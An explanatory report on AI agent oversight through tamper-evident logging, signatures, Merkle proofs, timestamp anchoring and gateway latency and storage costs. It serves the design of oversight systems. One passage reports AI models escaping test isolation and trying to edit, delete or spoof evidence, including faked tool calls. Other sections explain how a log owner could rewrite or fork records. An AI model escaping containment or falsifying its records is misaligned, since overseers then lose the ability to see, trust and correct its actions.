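# Can logging and verification provide oversight of AI outputs without slowing the model or adding mental work?

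## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Logging means recording what a computer system does as it does it, such as who sent a request, when, and what came back. Verification means checking that record, or the system behind it, against evidence that the system's operator cannot easily fake. Both are older than modern AI. As companies have begun to let AI systems read files, send messages and make payments, engineers and policy writers have proposed logging and verification as a form of oversight. Some of them also claim that software that only records, fingerprints and forwards data does not have to understand it, and can therefore run fast without interfering with the model and without anyone having to read the data as it passes through.

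If that is right, a company can oversee its AI with almost no added delay or mental work. But the claim combines several assertions about speed, records and the meaning of "oversight", which are easiest to separate with an example.

### One request, from the employee to the sent email

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a company's AI agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether the agent broke a policy, and who or what was responsible.

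The system is built around a language model, which takes in text and returns text. One such exchange is a model call. The model alone cannot open a file or send anything. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. An agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, whereas older software followed a fixed script. The harness is the program that runs this loop and passes messages between the model and its tools. Anthropic's policy post uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails a model works under, while its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also includes the loop, the tools and the handling of context. Liu (2026) also defines the term broadly in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University. In Liu's definition,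 a harness turns model output into outside action, keeps state from one model call to the next, limits which actions the model may take, and stores memory and observations outside the model. This report uses the broad sense because most logging happens inside the loop.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to email a customer a summary of the customer's account. The harness combines this request with its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text as a model call. The call goes through a gateway, a server that all the company's model calls must pass through. The model responds by proposing a call to the tool that opens customer files, with the customer's number filled in. If its permission settings allow the call, the harness runs the tool and adds the file's contents to the text for the next model call. The model then writes the email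 and proposes a second tool call, with a recipient, a message and an attachment. After another permission check, the email goes to the customer through the company's mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through. The harness keeps the whole sequence of model responses, tool calls and results.

Several points on this path can produce a record. The harness can write each step to a log, which is a list of dated entries in order. The model gateway can keep its own log of every call, including the time, the requested model and the text sent in both directions. In Zhao's (2026) version of the example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the mail gateway logs each delivery and computes a hash of every attachment. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and it changes if the data change. A separate server in Zhao's example issues permissions and logs each one. Other software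 can sign the entries, or use their hashes to link them into a chain so that later edits can be detected.

All of this is non-judging infrastructure (some advocates prefer "non-cognitive"), which records, hashes, signs or routes AI traffic without assessing what the text means. The mail gateway hashes an attachment the same way whether the file holds the correct customer's balance or another customer's medical history.

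### Recording, judging and stopping

Other controls on the same path depend on what the text means. An output filter blocks or rewrites text because of what it contains. A classifier, usually a smaller model, assigns text to a category such as "contains personal data", and filters often rely on one. In a human approval step, a person reads the proposed email and decides whether to send it. Anthropic's products let users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent may be free to read a calendar but have to ask before it sends an invitation. Only "needs approval" requires someone to read the proposed action before it happens.

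Real products mix these functions. Aegis, a checkpoint for tool calls that Nian and colleagues evaluate and partly built, extracts the text from each call, scans it for signs of risk, applies the company's policies, and then writes a signed record of the decision. The record-keeping is non-judging but the scanning is a filter, so evidence from Aegis reflects both functions rather than logging alone.

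Oversight is the ability to see what a system did, judge it against a standard, and act on that judgement. The company in the example may store every email its agent sends, but those emails go unjudged if no person or program compares them with its disclosure rules. Even if a compliance officer finds a breach, the company still lacks oversight if the officer has no authority to suspend the agent or warn the customer. The EU AI Act similarly treats recording and oversight as separate duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, while Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, override its output and stop it. Zhao notes that both duties apply from December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated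 products.

The definition doesn't specify when the judging and acting must happen, and people disagree about this. A 2026 article published by ISACA, the professional association of information-systems auditors, argues that a governed system must choose in real time whether to allow an action, constrain it, stop it or pass it to a person. In its test case, an employee asks an AI assistant about a sensitive transaction, and the assistant's search retrieves documents the employee has no clearance to see. By the time a reviewer finds this in a log, the employee has read the answer. Nian and colleagues give more weight to the period afterwards, since an allowed action still needs a trace and a blocked one still needs an explanation. Timing probably matters more for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, than for those a company can correct later, such as making a wrong entry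 in a customer file.

A layer that does not judge outputs, as filters, classifiers and people do, can still act on them. In one common arrangement, it checks for a permission before letting an action proceed. In Zhao's teaching case, company policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. An AI agent emails a document to a press address. Its chat interface has logged an employee's confirmation, but the server that issues grants has no grant for that email. The mail gateway only records deliveries, so the email goes out, and an auditor discovers the violation later. One of the remedies Zhao lists is to have the gateway check for the grant before delivering the email.

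With that change, the gateway can stop an email, but it still does not judge the text. It only compares the recipient and the attachment's hash with a list, so it lets through a ruinous attachment that has a grant. It also blocks any attachment without a grant, even a harmless one. If someone corrects a comma in the attachment after approval, the hash no longer matches and the gateway stops the email, even though its meaning is the same. This kind of gateway is therefore a non-judging layer that can act. It can enforce a structural rule, which can be decided from recorded fields alone, but not a semantic rule such as "disclose nothing confidential".

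In this arrangement, the judgement is made earlier, by the person who approved the grant. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) turns the same idea into a general design. An agent may take a consequential action only if separate outside authorities have each confirmed one of the action's preconditions, for example that someone has checked a prescription for drug interactions or that a licence is valid. A fixed rule then tests whether all the confirmations are present. The rule needs no understanding of medicine because the authorities supply it. The quality of the control depends on how carefully the authorities check, which the gateway's records don't show. Zhao lists what the approver understood among the things that cannot be recovered even when every record survives.

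### Four kinds of overhead

"Without overhead" is as slippery as "oversight", because recording can cost four different things.

Delay matters only on the response path, the steps that must finish before the user receives an output or a tool call runs. A gateway that forwards a call at once and writes its log entry a moment later adds almost no delay, but one that must find a grant before forwarding the call is on that path by design. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, including scanning, compared with one to thirty seconds for a typical model response.

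Computing and storage are separate costs, which the company pays even when users notice no delay. XSOC Corp, a vendor, told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that cryptographic audit work takes about 1.4 per cent of one processor core, and concluded that "tamper-evident logging is no longer a performance trade-off". The figure is the vendor's own and covers processing, not storing the text of every model call for years.

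Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and providers charge for them. A gateway that hashes traffic uses no tokens, but a harness that instructs the model to explain each step for the log does, and the user waits while the model writes. The model can end up rereading even a few added lines many times, because an agent's loop feeds its growing history back into the model at every step. Liu cites the agent platform Manus, whose loops read roughly a hundred tokens for each one they produce.

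Finally, oversight takes human attention. Anthropic observes that when a task takes dozens of actions, repeated requests for approval create friction and users sometimes ignore them. Its coding agent now has a mode that shows the user the whole plan at the start, for a single review. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on a discussion forum that the European Commission hosts, takes a harsher view. It argues that people anchor on confident, well-formatted text and defer to it automatically under time pressure, so no review process built on human cognition can catch a confident AI's errors. That conclusion is much too strong, since a reader who misses some errors still catches others. But the worry partly explains the appeal of layers that do not rely on anyone reading.

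"Mental work" can refer to a model's tokens or a person's attention, and a control that requires little of one may require a lot of the other. For example, a rule that an employee must approve every email the agent sends adds no work for the model and very little computation, but it may take up the employee's morning.

### The argument in five premises

*Invisible Governance Is Not Enough*, another post on the Commission's forum, expresses the hope behind non-judging layers. It asks how to design external governance layers that "remain non-intrusive to AI systems, yet fully auditable". The post is a contributor's opinion and leaves the question open. The ISACA article makes the opposing complaint about most companies' current AI systems: "They can log what happened. They cannot interrupt what is about to happen."

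Between the two lies an argument that neither spells out. Applied to the company's email agent, it runs as follows.

1. Recording is cheap. Logging, hashing and signing the agent's steps adds little delay, little computing and storage, few or no tokens, and no demand on anyone's attention.
2. The record is unaltered. Each entry still reads as it did when the software wrote it. This property is integrity.
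3. The record is complete. Every relevant event has an entry, including the email that the agent sent on a second attempt after the first one failed. This property is completeness.
4. The record identifies the system that acted. If an entry names a certain model as the source of the email, that model did produce it, running in the way the provider stated.
5. A record with these properties is oversight.

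The claim's promise of speed and ease rests on premise 1. The next three premises concern whether the record can be trusted, and each can fail while the others hold. A log can be free of tampering and still lack a relevant email, because a hash protects only the entries that exist. A log can also contain every email but name the wrong model for all of them. Engineers can investigate these four premises by measuring delays, attacking logs and comparing one party's records with another's. Premise 5 is a claim about what oversight consists of, so measuring delays cannot test it, and a critic could accept the first four premises and still reject it.

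How much the argument proves also depends on which of two conclusions someone draws from it. The strong conclusion is that recording replaces evaluation, so a company with a trustworthy, low-overhead record no longer needs a person or a model to assess what its agent writes. The weak conclusion is that recording supports evaluation by giving the assessor a reliable record to work from.

Few writers defend the strong conclusion outright. *The AI Audit Trail From AI Policy to AI Proof*, an earlier ISACA article by the same author, comes close with the slogan "Policy is intent. Proof is governance." But the proof it calls for includes whether a policy check ran and whether a safeguard blocked the response, so it assumes that something did the checking. *Invisible Governance Is Not Enough* presents its external layer as complementing the controls already inside AI systems. *AGL-1* (2026), which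 proposes a governance layer for large companies, states that "the goal is not merely to collect logs".

Nian and colleagues state the weak conclusion most firmly. They say that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, meaning that the system preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reach a verdict. A good record is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and they treat auditing, which involves reconstructing what the agent did and checking it against policy, as a further task that somebody has to carry out.

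For the company with the email agent, the choice between the two conclusions is partly a question of budget. If the strong conclusion is true, the company can keep the logs and let its reviewers go. If only the weak one is true, the reviewers stay and have better material to work with, but their hours are part of the cost of oversight even if each log entry takes less than a millisecond to write.

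## What hashes and signatures prove about a record

Once the recipient complains about the email, the agent's log becomes evidence, and some of the people who can edit it may have a reason to. An administrator who set the agent's permissions too loosely could remove the only sign of the mistake by changing one line. Cryptography supports Premise 2, that the record is unaltered, well, provided that someone other than the log's owner holds part of the evidence.

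These methods predate language models. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) links records by their hashes so that nobody can back-date a document. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) shows how to protect the log of a computer that an attacker might later take over. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the hashes in a tree so that auditors can check very large logs quickly. Recent recorders for AI agents mostly recombine these ideas.

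### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the harness logs three steps of the email task. The four-character hashes below are invented; SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

| Entry | What it records | Stored hash of the entry before | Hash of this whole entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, opened customer file 4471 | 0000 | 9f3a |
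| 2 | 10:03, permission check passed for one email | 9f3a | 41c7 |
| 3 | 10:04, sent the email to the customer | 41c7 | d20b |

Entry 1 has no predecessor, so it stores zeros in place of a hash. The harness hashes all of entry 1 and stores the result, 9f3a, in entry 2. It then hashes entry 2, including the 9f3a, and stores the result, 41c7, in entry 3. Each stored hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. A verifier, the program that checks the log later, recomputes each entry's hash and compares it with the one stored in the next entry.

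Suppose the administrator changes the file number in entry 1 from 4471 to 4417. The hash of entry 1 becomes, say, 6be8, but entry 2 still contains 9f3a, so the verifier reports a mismatch. If the administrator deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 comes directly after entry 1 and contains 41c7 where it should contain 9f3a. Swapping entries 2 and 3 causes the same mismatch, because entry 3 again comes directly after entry 1. The check shows that something changed and roughly where, but it can't restore the original text.

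The administrator can change the recipient's address in entry 3 without being detected, because no later entry contains d20b and every comparison still succeeds. Deleting entry 3 also goes unnoticed, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) note in *BioFirewall* that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log that someone has cut short looks the same as one that never had more entries. This matters because the newest entries are often the ones in dispute.

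A hash depends on the exact characters in a record, so two programs that log the same event will get different hashes if they order the fields differently, or if one writes 5.0 and the other writes 5. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats a fixed format as part of the security design. Without one, an unaltered record can fail the check, and a company that altered a record can blame the formatting when the check fails.

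### Why someone else must hold a checkpoint

A more careful administrator than the one in the example would edit entry 1, compute its new hash, 6be8, and write it into entry 2, then hash entry 2 again and write that result into entry 3. The rewritten chain would pass every comparison. A computer can quickly repeat these steps for a log of a million entries.

Designers of AI recorders acknowledge that someone with full control of a recorder can rewrite its log undetected. BioFirewall screens AI-written plans for editing genomes and keeps a chained log of its decisions. Ali and colleagues explain that one administrator controls both the log and the verifier in the current release, so the chain exposes accidental corruption and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by the administrator. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) gives the same warning about a gateway that authorises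 agents' tool calls. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a recorder for agents on personal computers. Its guarantees don't cover a user with full control of the machine, who could stop the recorder and rebuild the log.

The remedy is to give another party a checkpoint, a hash that summarises the log at one moment. At 10:05 the company sends its outside auditor the number of entries (three) and the latest hash (d20b). If anyone later changes, removes or reorders any of those entries, the third entry will no longer hash to d20b, even if the forger recomputes the whole chain. The checkpoint also covers the last entry, which the chain alone did not. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, a 2026 paper on records of what a model has been told, a checkpoint also contains an identifier for the log, so that the owner cannot present a different log instead.

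*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) states that, in general, a signed, hash-linked log is tamper-evident only relative to a trusted copy of its latest hash, or checkpoint. Entries written since the last checkpoint can still be rewritten without detection. A checkpoint also covers only what the company chose to log, and Zhao proves that omitting an action leaves both the log and its checkpoint valid.

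### Signatures and the holder of the key

A signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the harness signs every entry, an intruder who reaches the stored log can edit entries and recompute hashes but can't sign the edited entries. Signatures don't protect the log from anyone who controls the private key.

BioFirewall's default key sits in the same running program as the screening software. For real deployments, Ali and colleagues call for a key in separate hardware or a managed store, and for a verifier that cannot sign. Even then, someone must still be trusted with the key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) names this trust as the sharpest assumption in *NovaFabric*, a system that seals complete agent runs as evidence, because a key custodian can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

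Some designs give the signing key to someone with different interests. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it, so the company running the agent doesn't vouch for itself. In the email example, an outside mail provider could sign the receipts. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026), the key belongs to the human who decides whether a halted agent may resume. The agent's software assembles the evidence, the person adds a decision, and the person's signature covers both. The software can't forge the approval, and the person can't later deny it, although in either design a thief with the key could sign in the holder's place.

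A valid signature shows that the holder of a key attested to a record, but the record may still be false. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* distinguishes attesting to a record from writing the message quoted in it. If the harness signs an entry reading "the employee approved this email", the signature shows that the harness attested to the entry, but not whether the employee approved the email.

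Schneier and Kelsey designed their log to protect entries written before an attacker takes over the logging machine. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A_0. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication tag, a short code that nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, so the attacker can't compute the earlier keys or forge replacements for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can recompute every key and check the whole log.

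Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker gains control of the logging machine, because the attacker then decides what it writes. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, and can only expose it when the logging machine next contacts the trusted one. Their method assumes that the log is set up honestly, so it does little against a company that intends from the beginning to keep a copy of A_0.

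This limit already matters in practice for AI agents. Brömme discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, documented attempts to edit, delete or spoof evidence in the transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. Checkpoints stored out of the agents' reach would expose later edits or deletions in the records they cover. But a faked tool call is already false when the software logs it, so a hash chain can show only that the false entry hasn't changed since.

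### Proving one entry among eight

To connect a single entry in a chain to the latest checkpoint, an auditor has to follow every link in between. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one randomly chosen event in a chain of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data. Their tree-based log produced a 3-kilobyte proof.

The structure is a Merkle tree. For a log of eight entries, the software first hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring hashes in pairs, so h1 and h2 give h12, and the other pairs give h34, h56 and h78. Hashing those in pairs gives h1234 and h5678, and the hash of these two is the root, which serves as the checkpoint.

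Suppose the auditor holds the root and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The company provides entry 3 and only three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then does the following.

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Join h3 with h4 and hash the pair to get h34.
3. Join h12 with h34 and hash the pair to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 with h5678, hash the pair, and compare the result with the root.

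If the two match, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the company issued the checkpoint. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor can check it without receiving the text of the other seven entries. A company that had altered entry 3 would have to find different data that hash to the same root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Zhang reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, for a log of 10,000 entries.

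The tree also lets an auditor compare two checkpoints. If the auditor kept h1234 from when the log had four entries, the company can supply h5678, and the auditor can check that the two hashes together produce the new root. If they do, the first four entries haven't changed.

Crosby and Wallach treat the log's owner as untrusted from the start, and they show how an owner who expects no audit can return to an earlier point and write a different history from there. This creates a fork, two logs with the same beginning. The company could show one to the customer and the other to a regulator, and each would pass every internal check. The customer and regulator can detect the fork only if they compare checkpoints, or if the company must publish its checkpoints where both can see them. In NovaFabric, independent witnesses countersign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. These checks don't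 require a person to read the emails, but a party outside the company has to keep running them.

### Timestamps and public anchors

A timestamping service can be that outside party. In Haber and Stornetta's basic scheme, a client sends the service only the hash of a document, so the service never sees the text. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. A dishonest service could still sign a false date, so Haber and Stornetta had each certificate include data from the one before it. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it into a sequence of certificates that other clients already hold. The remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a chain of certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

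According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the idea since 1995, and its current hash has appeared in the *New York Times*. A printed hash makes a good checkpoint because nobody can recall thousands of newspapers. Most timestamping services now follow the RFC 3161 standard, under which an authority signs a statement that a given hash existed at a given time. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed mandates, proposes using timestamps from providers that meet the EU's "qualified" standard, because EU law presumes that a checkpoint with such a timestamp is intact.

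A timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time. If the harness logs the email at 10:04 and the company timestamps the log at midnight, the company had almost fourteen hours to alter the log.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine these methods in one system and add a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Their recorder turns every tool call into an event, links the events in a hash chain and, in the main tests, closes a batch after each hundred events. They call a batch an epoch. When an epoch closes, the recorder computes

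`R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})`

In this formula, R_t is the epoch root for epoch number t, and R_{t-1} is the epoch root for the previous epoch. M_t is the root of the Merkle tree built from the events in epoch t. H is the hash function, and || means that the recorder writes one value directly after the other. The first epoch has no predecessor, so 32 zero bytes take the place of R_{t-1}.

The formula is again a hash chain, with whole epochs as its entries. The recorder sends each epoch's root, R_t, to the blockchain with a pointer to the previous root, which is called anchoring. No event content leaves the company in this step. If someone removes epoch 7, the published root of epoch 8 no longer matches the remaining epochs. Anyone who later receives an event and its inclusion proof can check them against the public root without trusting the company.

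An intruder could still rewrite events in an open epoch. At one event per second, an epoch of 100 events leaves a 100-second window for this. Epochs of ten events shorten the window to ten seconds but need ten times as many anchors. An operator could also delay anchoring on purpose, so someone has to check that the roots arrive on schedule.

Public anchoring is often more than a company needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits. They consider a timestamp authority or shared log simpler when both sides already agree on whom to trust, and recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have no such agreement. The company with the email agent could probably use a timestamping service instead, as long as it stamps the log often.

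### How the Agent Flight Recorder performed

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer contributes. They generated a log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at eight evenly spaced positions and at the last two events. At each of these ten positions, they tried an edit, a deletion, a reordering and a fork. The table gives the share of attempts that the verifier detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Full system with anchoring |
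|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions at one position in ten, the final event, as expected from the three-entry example. The Merkle tree detected these changes because the recorder had already stored the final event's hash when it sealed the epoch. Only anchoring detected forks, because both branches were internally valid and the published roots were needed to identify the one the recorder had committed to.

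The 90% figure depends on which positions were tested. With 999 interior positions and the final one, the same chain would have scored 99.9%, with the same weakness. The workloads were synthetic, but this probably matters little for tamper detection because a hash function works the same way on program-generated and real events.

The attacker's behaviour matters more. The chain caught the interior edits only because the test left the later hashes unchanged. An owner who recomputed them would have defeated the chain, and one who also rebuilt the stored tree would have defeated that layer too, unless a copy of an earlier root was already outside the owner's control. Other projects report similar results. NovaFabric's verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering tried on it, and Fernandez's caught all nine kinds of attack on 200 signed records. These results are good evidence that the programmers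 implemented the mathematics correctly, but we can learn little from them about how well a particular company's arrangements for keys and checkpoints would withstand a determined insider.

### Logs that hold only hashes

A company can keep customer data out of a log that outsiders can inspect by storing only hashes there and keeping the text in a separate, protected place. An auditor can then see how many events the log contains and in what order, and can check whether a text the company produces matches the logged hash. Equal hashes also show that the attachment an employee approved is the file that was sent, without revealing its contents.

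The hashes don't show whether the email disclosed anything confidential. Someone has to read the text to find that out. If the company has lost or destroyed the text, no one can recover it from the hash, and the log proves only that some text existed.

Yet a hash can reveal text that is short or easy to guess. An outsider who suspects that a field contains "approved" or "denied" can hash both words and see which one matches. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly try them all.

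In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that hash all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that an inspector can check it later. They also worked out how such hashes could reveal a model's outputs. Models often send their answers one token at a time, from a typical vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covers one token and nothing unpredictable, the inspector can hash the whole vocabulary in advance and look up every token.

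Longer passages are harder to recover from a hash. A specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second can compute about 5.2 × 10^20 in a month, enough to try every sequence of up to three tokens. But real text is predictable, and if only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, the chip can recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens in that time. Cankaya and colleagues regard this as a worst case, since the inputs to their device are longer and an attacker's chip would probably hash them ten to a hundred times more slowly. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time.

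The usual defence is a salt, a random value that the software adds before hashing. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, combines each tool call's name and arguments with a fresh 32-byte salt. An outsider who doesn't know the salt can't check guesses against the hash. An agent that needs to prove one decision reveals the arguments and salt for that decision and keeps the others hidden.

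The Agent Flight Recorder allows similar selective disclosure by encrypting each event's content with a separate key. It derives one key per epoch from a master secret, then derives each event's key from the epoch key and the event's identifier. These steps can't be reversed, so an event key reveals neither the epoch key nor any other event's key.

Suppose an auditor wants to examine three events out of a thousand. The tool name and time are readable in each record, so the auditor can use them to choose. The company hands over the keys for those three events, and the auditor decrypts them, checks that each text matches the hash in its record, and follows the inclusion proof to the anchored root. The other 997 events stay encrypted. However, the recorder hashes the text before encrypting it, so anyone who sees a record can still test guesses about its text against the hash, unless the text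 includes something unpredictable.

Schneier and Kelsey described an early version of this in 1998, in which a trusted machine gave each reader keys to only the entries they were allowed to see. In the newer design the company hands out the keys, so disclosure stays narrow only if the auditor accepts keys to single entries. If a court orders the company to surrender an epoch key, whoever receives it can open all hundred events in that epoch.

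## What recording and routing cost in time, tokens and storage

Premise 1, that recording is cheap, depends partly on how much of the hashing, signing and sending of checkpoints falls on the response path. For each step of an agent's task,

`time per step = model time + tool time + everything else that must finish before the next step`

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's own gateway, which carries about 200 billion tokens a day. The gateway must check who is calling and whether they may use the model before it sends the request on. The service that compiles usage statistics receives only a copy of the traffic, so callers don't wait for it.

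A streamed reply can arrive in thousands of small chunks, so even a short delay on each one adds up. If each of 1,000 chunks waited one millisecond for a separate program, the reply would take a second longer. To avoid this, PayPal's gateway normally translates the chunks and counts their tokens inside the proxy that forwards them.

### Measured delays

Bindschaedler and colleagues timed the Agent Flight Recorder on 10,000 synthetic events, in 30 runs on one Apple computer. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with 20 for an unprotected plain log. The slowest one per cent took about 30 milliseconds or more, roughly 600 times the median, because the recorder closes a batch and signs a blockchain transaction at every hundredth event. A live system could send that transaction in the background. On 38 events from real coding tasks, the full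 system added a median of about 14 microseconds to plain logging.

The time per entry varies more among other recorders. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds the log into an operating system's core, reports 0.73 microseconds per hash-chained entry. Zhang's recorder for personal computers takes 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, mostly for storage. But Zhang started each test with an empty log, and the software reloads all the tree's hashes whenever it adds an entry, so each addition takes longer as the log grows. Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 entries for this reason, but describes the problem as fixable.

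Gateways add more delay because each call has to travel to another program and back. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a plain relay for model calls added a median of 3.7 milliseconds, or 5.7 when it ran in a protected area of the processor. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, timed their tool-call gateway over 1,000 consecutive calls. They measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds, as given earlier, 14.7 at the 95th percentile and 23.1 at the 99th. These tests used a local deployment, so they show little about delays over long network distances or under heavy traffic.

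*Cooldown Landmines* (2026), a security study of the open-source gateway LiteLLM, provides an outside measurement of the gateway under load. Its tests used a simple stand-in for the model and varied the number of simultaneous requests.

| Simultaneous requests | Median response time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 ms | 5.5 ms |
| 16 | 19 ms | 53 ms |
| 32 | 80 ms | 431 ms |

The gateway, its database and its cache all ran on one Apple computer, so delays would probably be shorter on a company's servers. But the median delay rose 25-fold from the lightest load to the heaviest, so figures from an idle gateway are a poor guide to delays under load.

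PayPal's results show that delay can stay constant as load rises if the servers have spare capacity. Sasidharan and colleagues measured a median delay of 4 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 11 on two small server instances, at both about 1,100 and about 2,300 requests a second. They didn't test higher rates. All the simulated users shared one credential, which made the identity check unusually quick, and the measurement excludes time spent processing the reply.

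A gateway without enough capacity can cause delays that people notice. *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025) compared a web gateway with direct access to the models behind it. At 500 and 1,000 simultaneous requests, the median wait for the first token was nearly a second (42%) longer through the gateway. The delay appeared when the graphics processors could handle the load, so the gateway was probably the bottleneck.

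### A task with 2,000 tool calls

If an agent makes 2,000 tool calls and the model needs five seconds to produce each one, model time is 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. The comparison leaves out tool time because it is the same with or without a log. The table multiplies typical delays by 2,000.

| Addition | Delay per call | Delay over the task | Share of model time |
|---|---|---|---|
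| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 µs | 0.1 s | 0.001% |
| Aegis gateway | 8.3 ms | 17 s | 0.17% |
| LiteLLM with 32 simultaneous requests | 80 ms | 160 s | 1.6% |
| 100-token explanation by the model | 2 s | 4,000 s | 40% |

Multiplying medians leaves out the occasional slow call. The recorder would sign 20 batches during the task, taking about 30 milliseconds each time. If the agent waited for all of them, its total would rise from 0.1 to about 0.7 seconds. If every Aegis call were as slow as the 99th percentile, the gateway would add 46 seconds, still less than half a per cent of model time.

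At 50 tokens a second, the model takes two seconds to write each 100-token explanation, which lengthens the task to almost 3 hours and 53 minutes. At 200 tokens a second, the explanations would still add 1,000 seconds, about 60 times the delay from Aegis.

The company would also pay for 200,000 extra output tokens, and possibly for many more input tokens. If the harness keeps every explanation in the agent's history, the model rereads the first one 1,999 times, the second one 1,998 times, and so on. The total is

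`100 × (1,999 + 1,998 + ... + 1) = 199,900,000 tokens`

Providers charge less for repeated text that they have cached. The harness could also avoid the rereading by moving each explanation to the log and deleting it from the history, but the model would still need 4,000 seconds to write the explanations.

An outside recorder avoids these costs because it only copies the tool name and arguments, which the model must write anyway to call the tool. Saving reasoning that the model has already written wouldn't slow the model down either, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their records because its form varies between models, it can raise privacy problems, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

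Recording from outside the model therefore adds almost no time and no tokens, while asking the model to report on itself can add a lot of both. An outside record can sometimes save tokens. PayPal's gateway compares the tools that users offer a model with those the model calls, then tells users how many tokens they could save by removing the unused ones, whose descriptions otherwise take up tokens in every request.

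These percentages are small because the model calls are slow. If a small model responded in 100 milliseconds, the median Aegis delay would be 8% of model time instead of 0.17%.

### Storing the record and storing the text

The Agent Flight Recorder's log takes 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for the plain log. The 2,000-call task would fill about one megabyte, which costs almost nothing to store. But the recorder stores the full content of events separately, and that can take up far more space.

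An agent's model calls are especially large because each one repeats the history so far. If every step adds two kilobytes of text and the harness never shortens the history, 2,000 steps add four megabytes of new text. A gateway that saves every request in full stores about four gigabytes. The company can avoid most of this storage by saving each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash.

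At a large company, even efficient storage becomes a real expense. PayPal's 200 billion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, amount to 800 gigabytes of uncompressed text. Its usage records, which include the caller's identity, token counts and costs, take up much less space but don't show what anyone wrote. Premise 1 is therefore more likely to hold for a log of hashes and events than for an archive of every model input and output.

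Searching and checking a log also take time, but an agent doesn't normally have to wait for this. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two types of query on a 50,000-line log took 0.16 and 0.68 seconds.

### When logging fails

A company that wants logging with "no slowdown" must also decide what the agent does when the logger stops working. If the disk that holds an email agent's log fills up in the middle of a task, the agent can wait until someone clears space, which keeps the record complete but stops the work, or it can continue at full speed and leave a gap in the record. A logger that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, so the company must accept losing up to nine hours of either the agent's work or the record of it.

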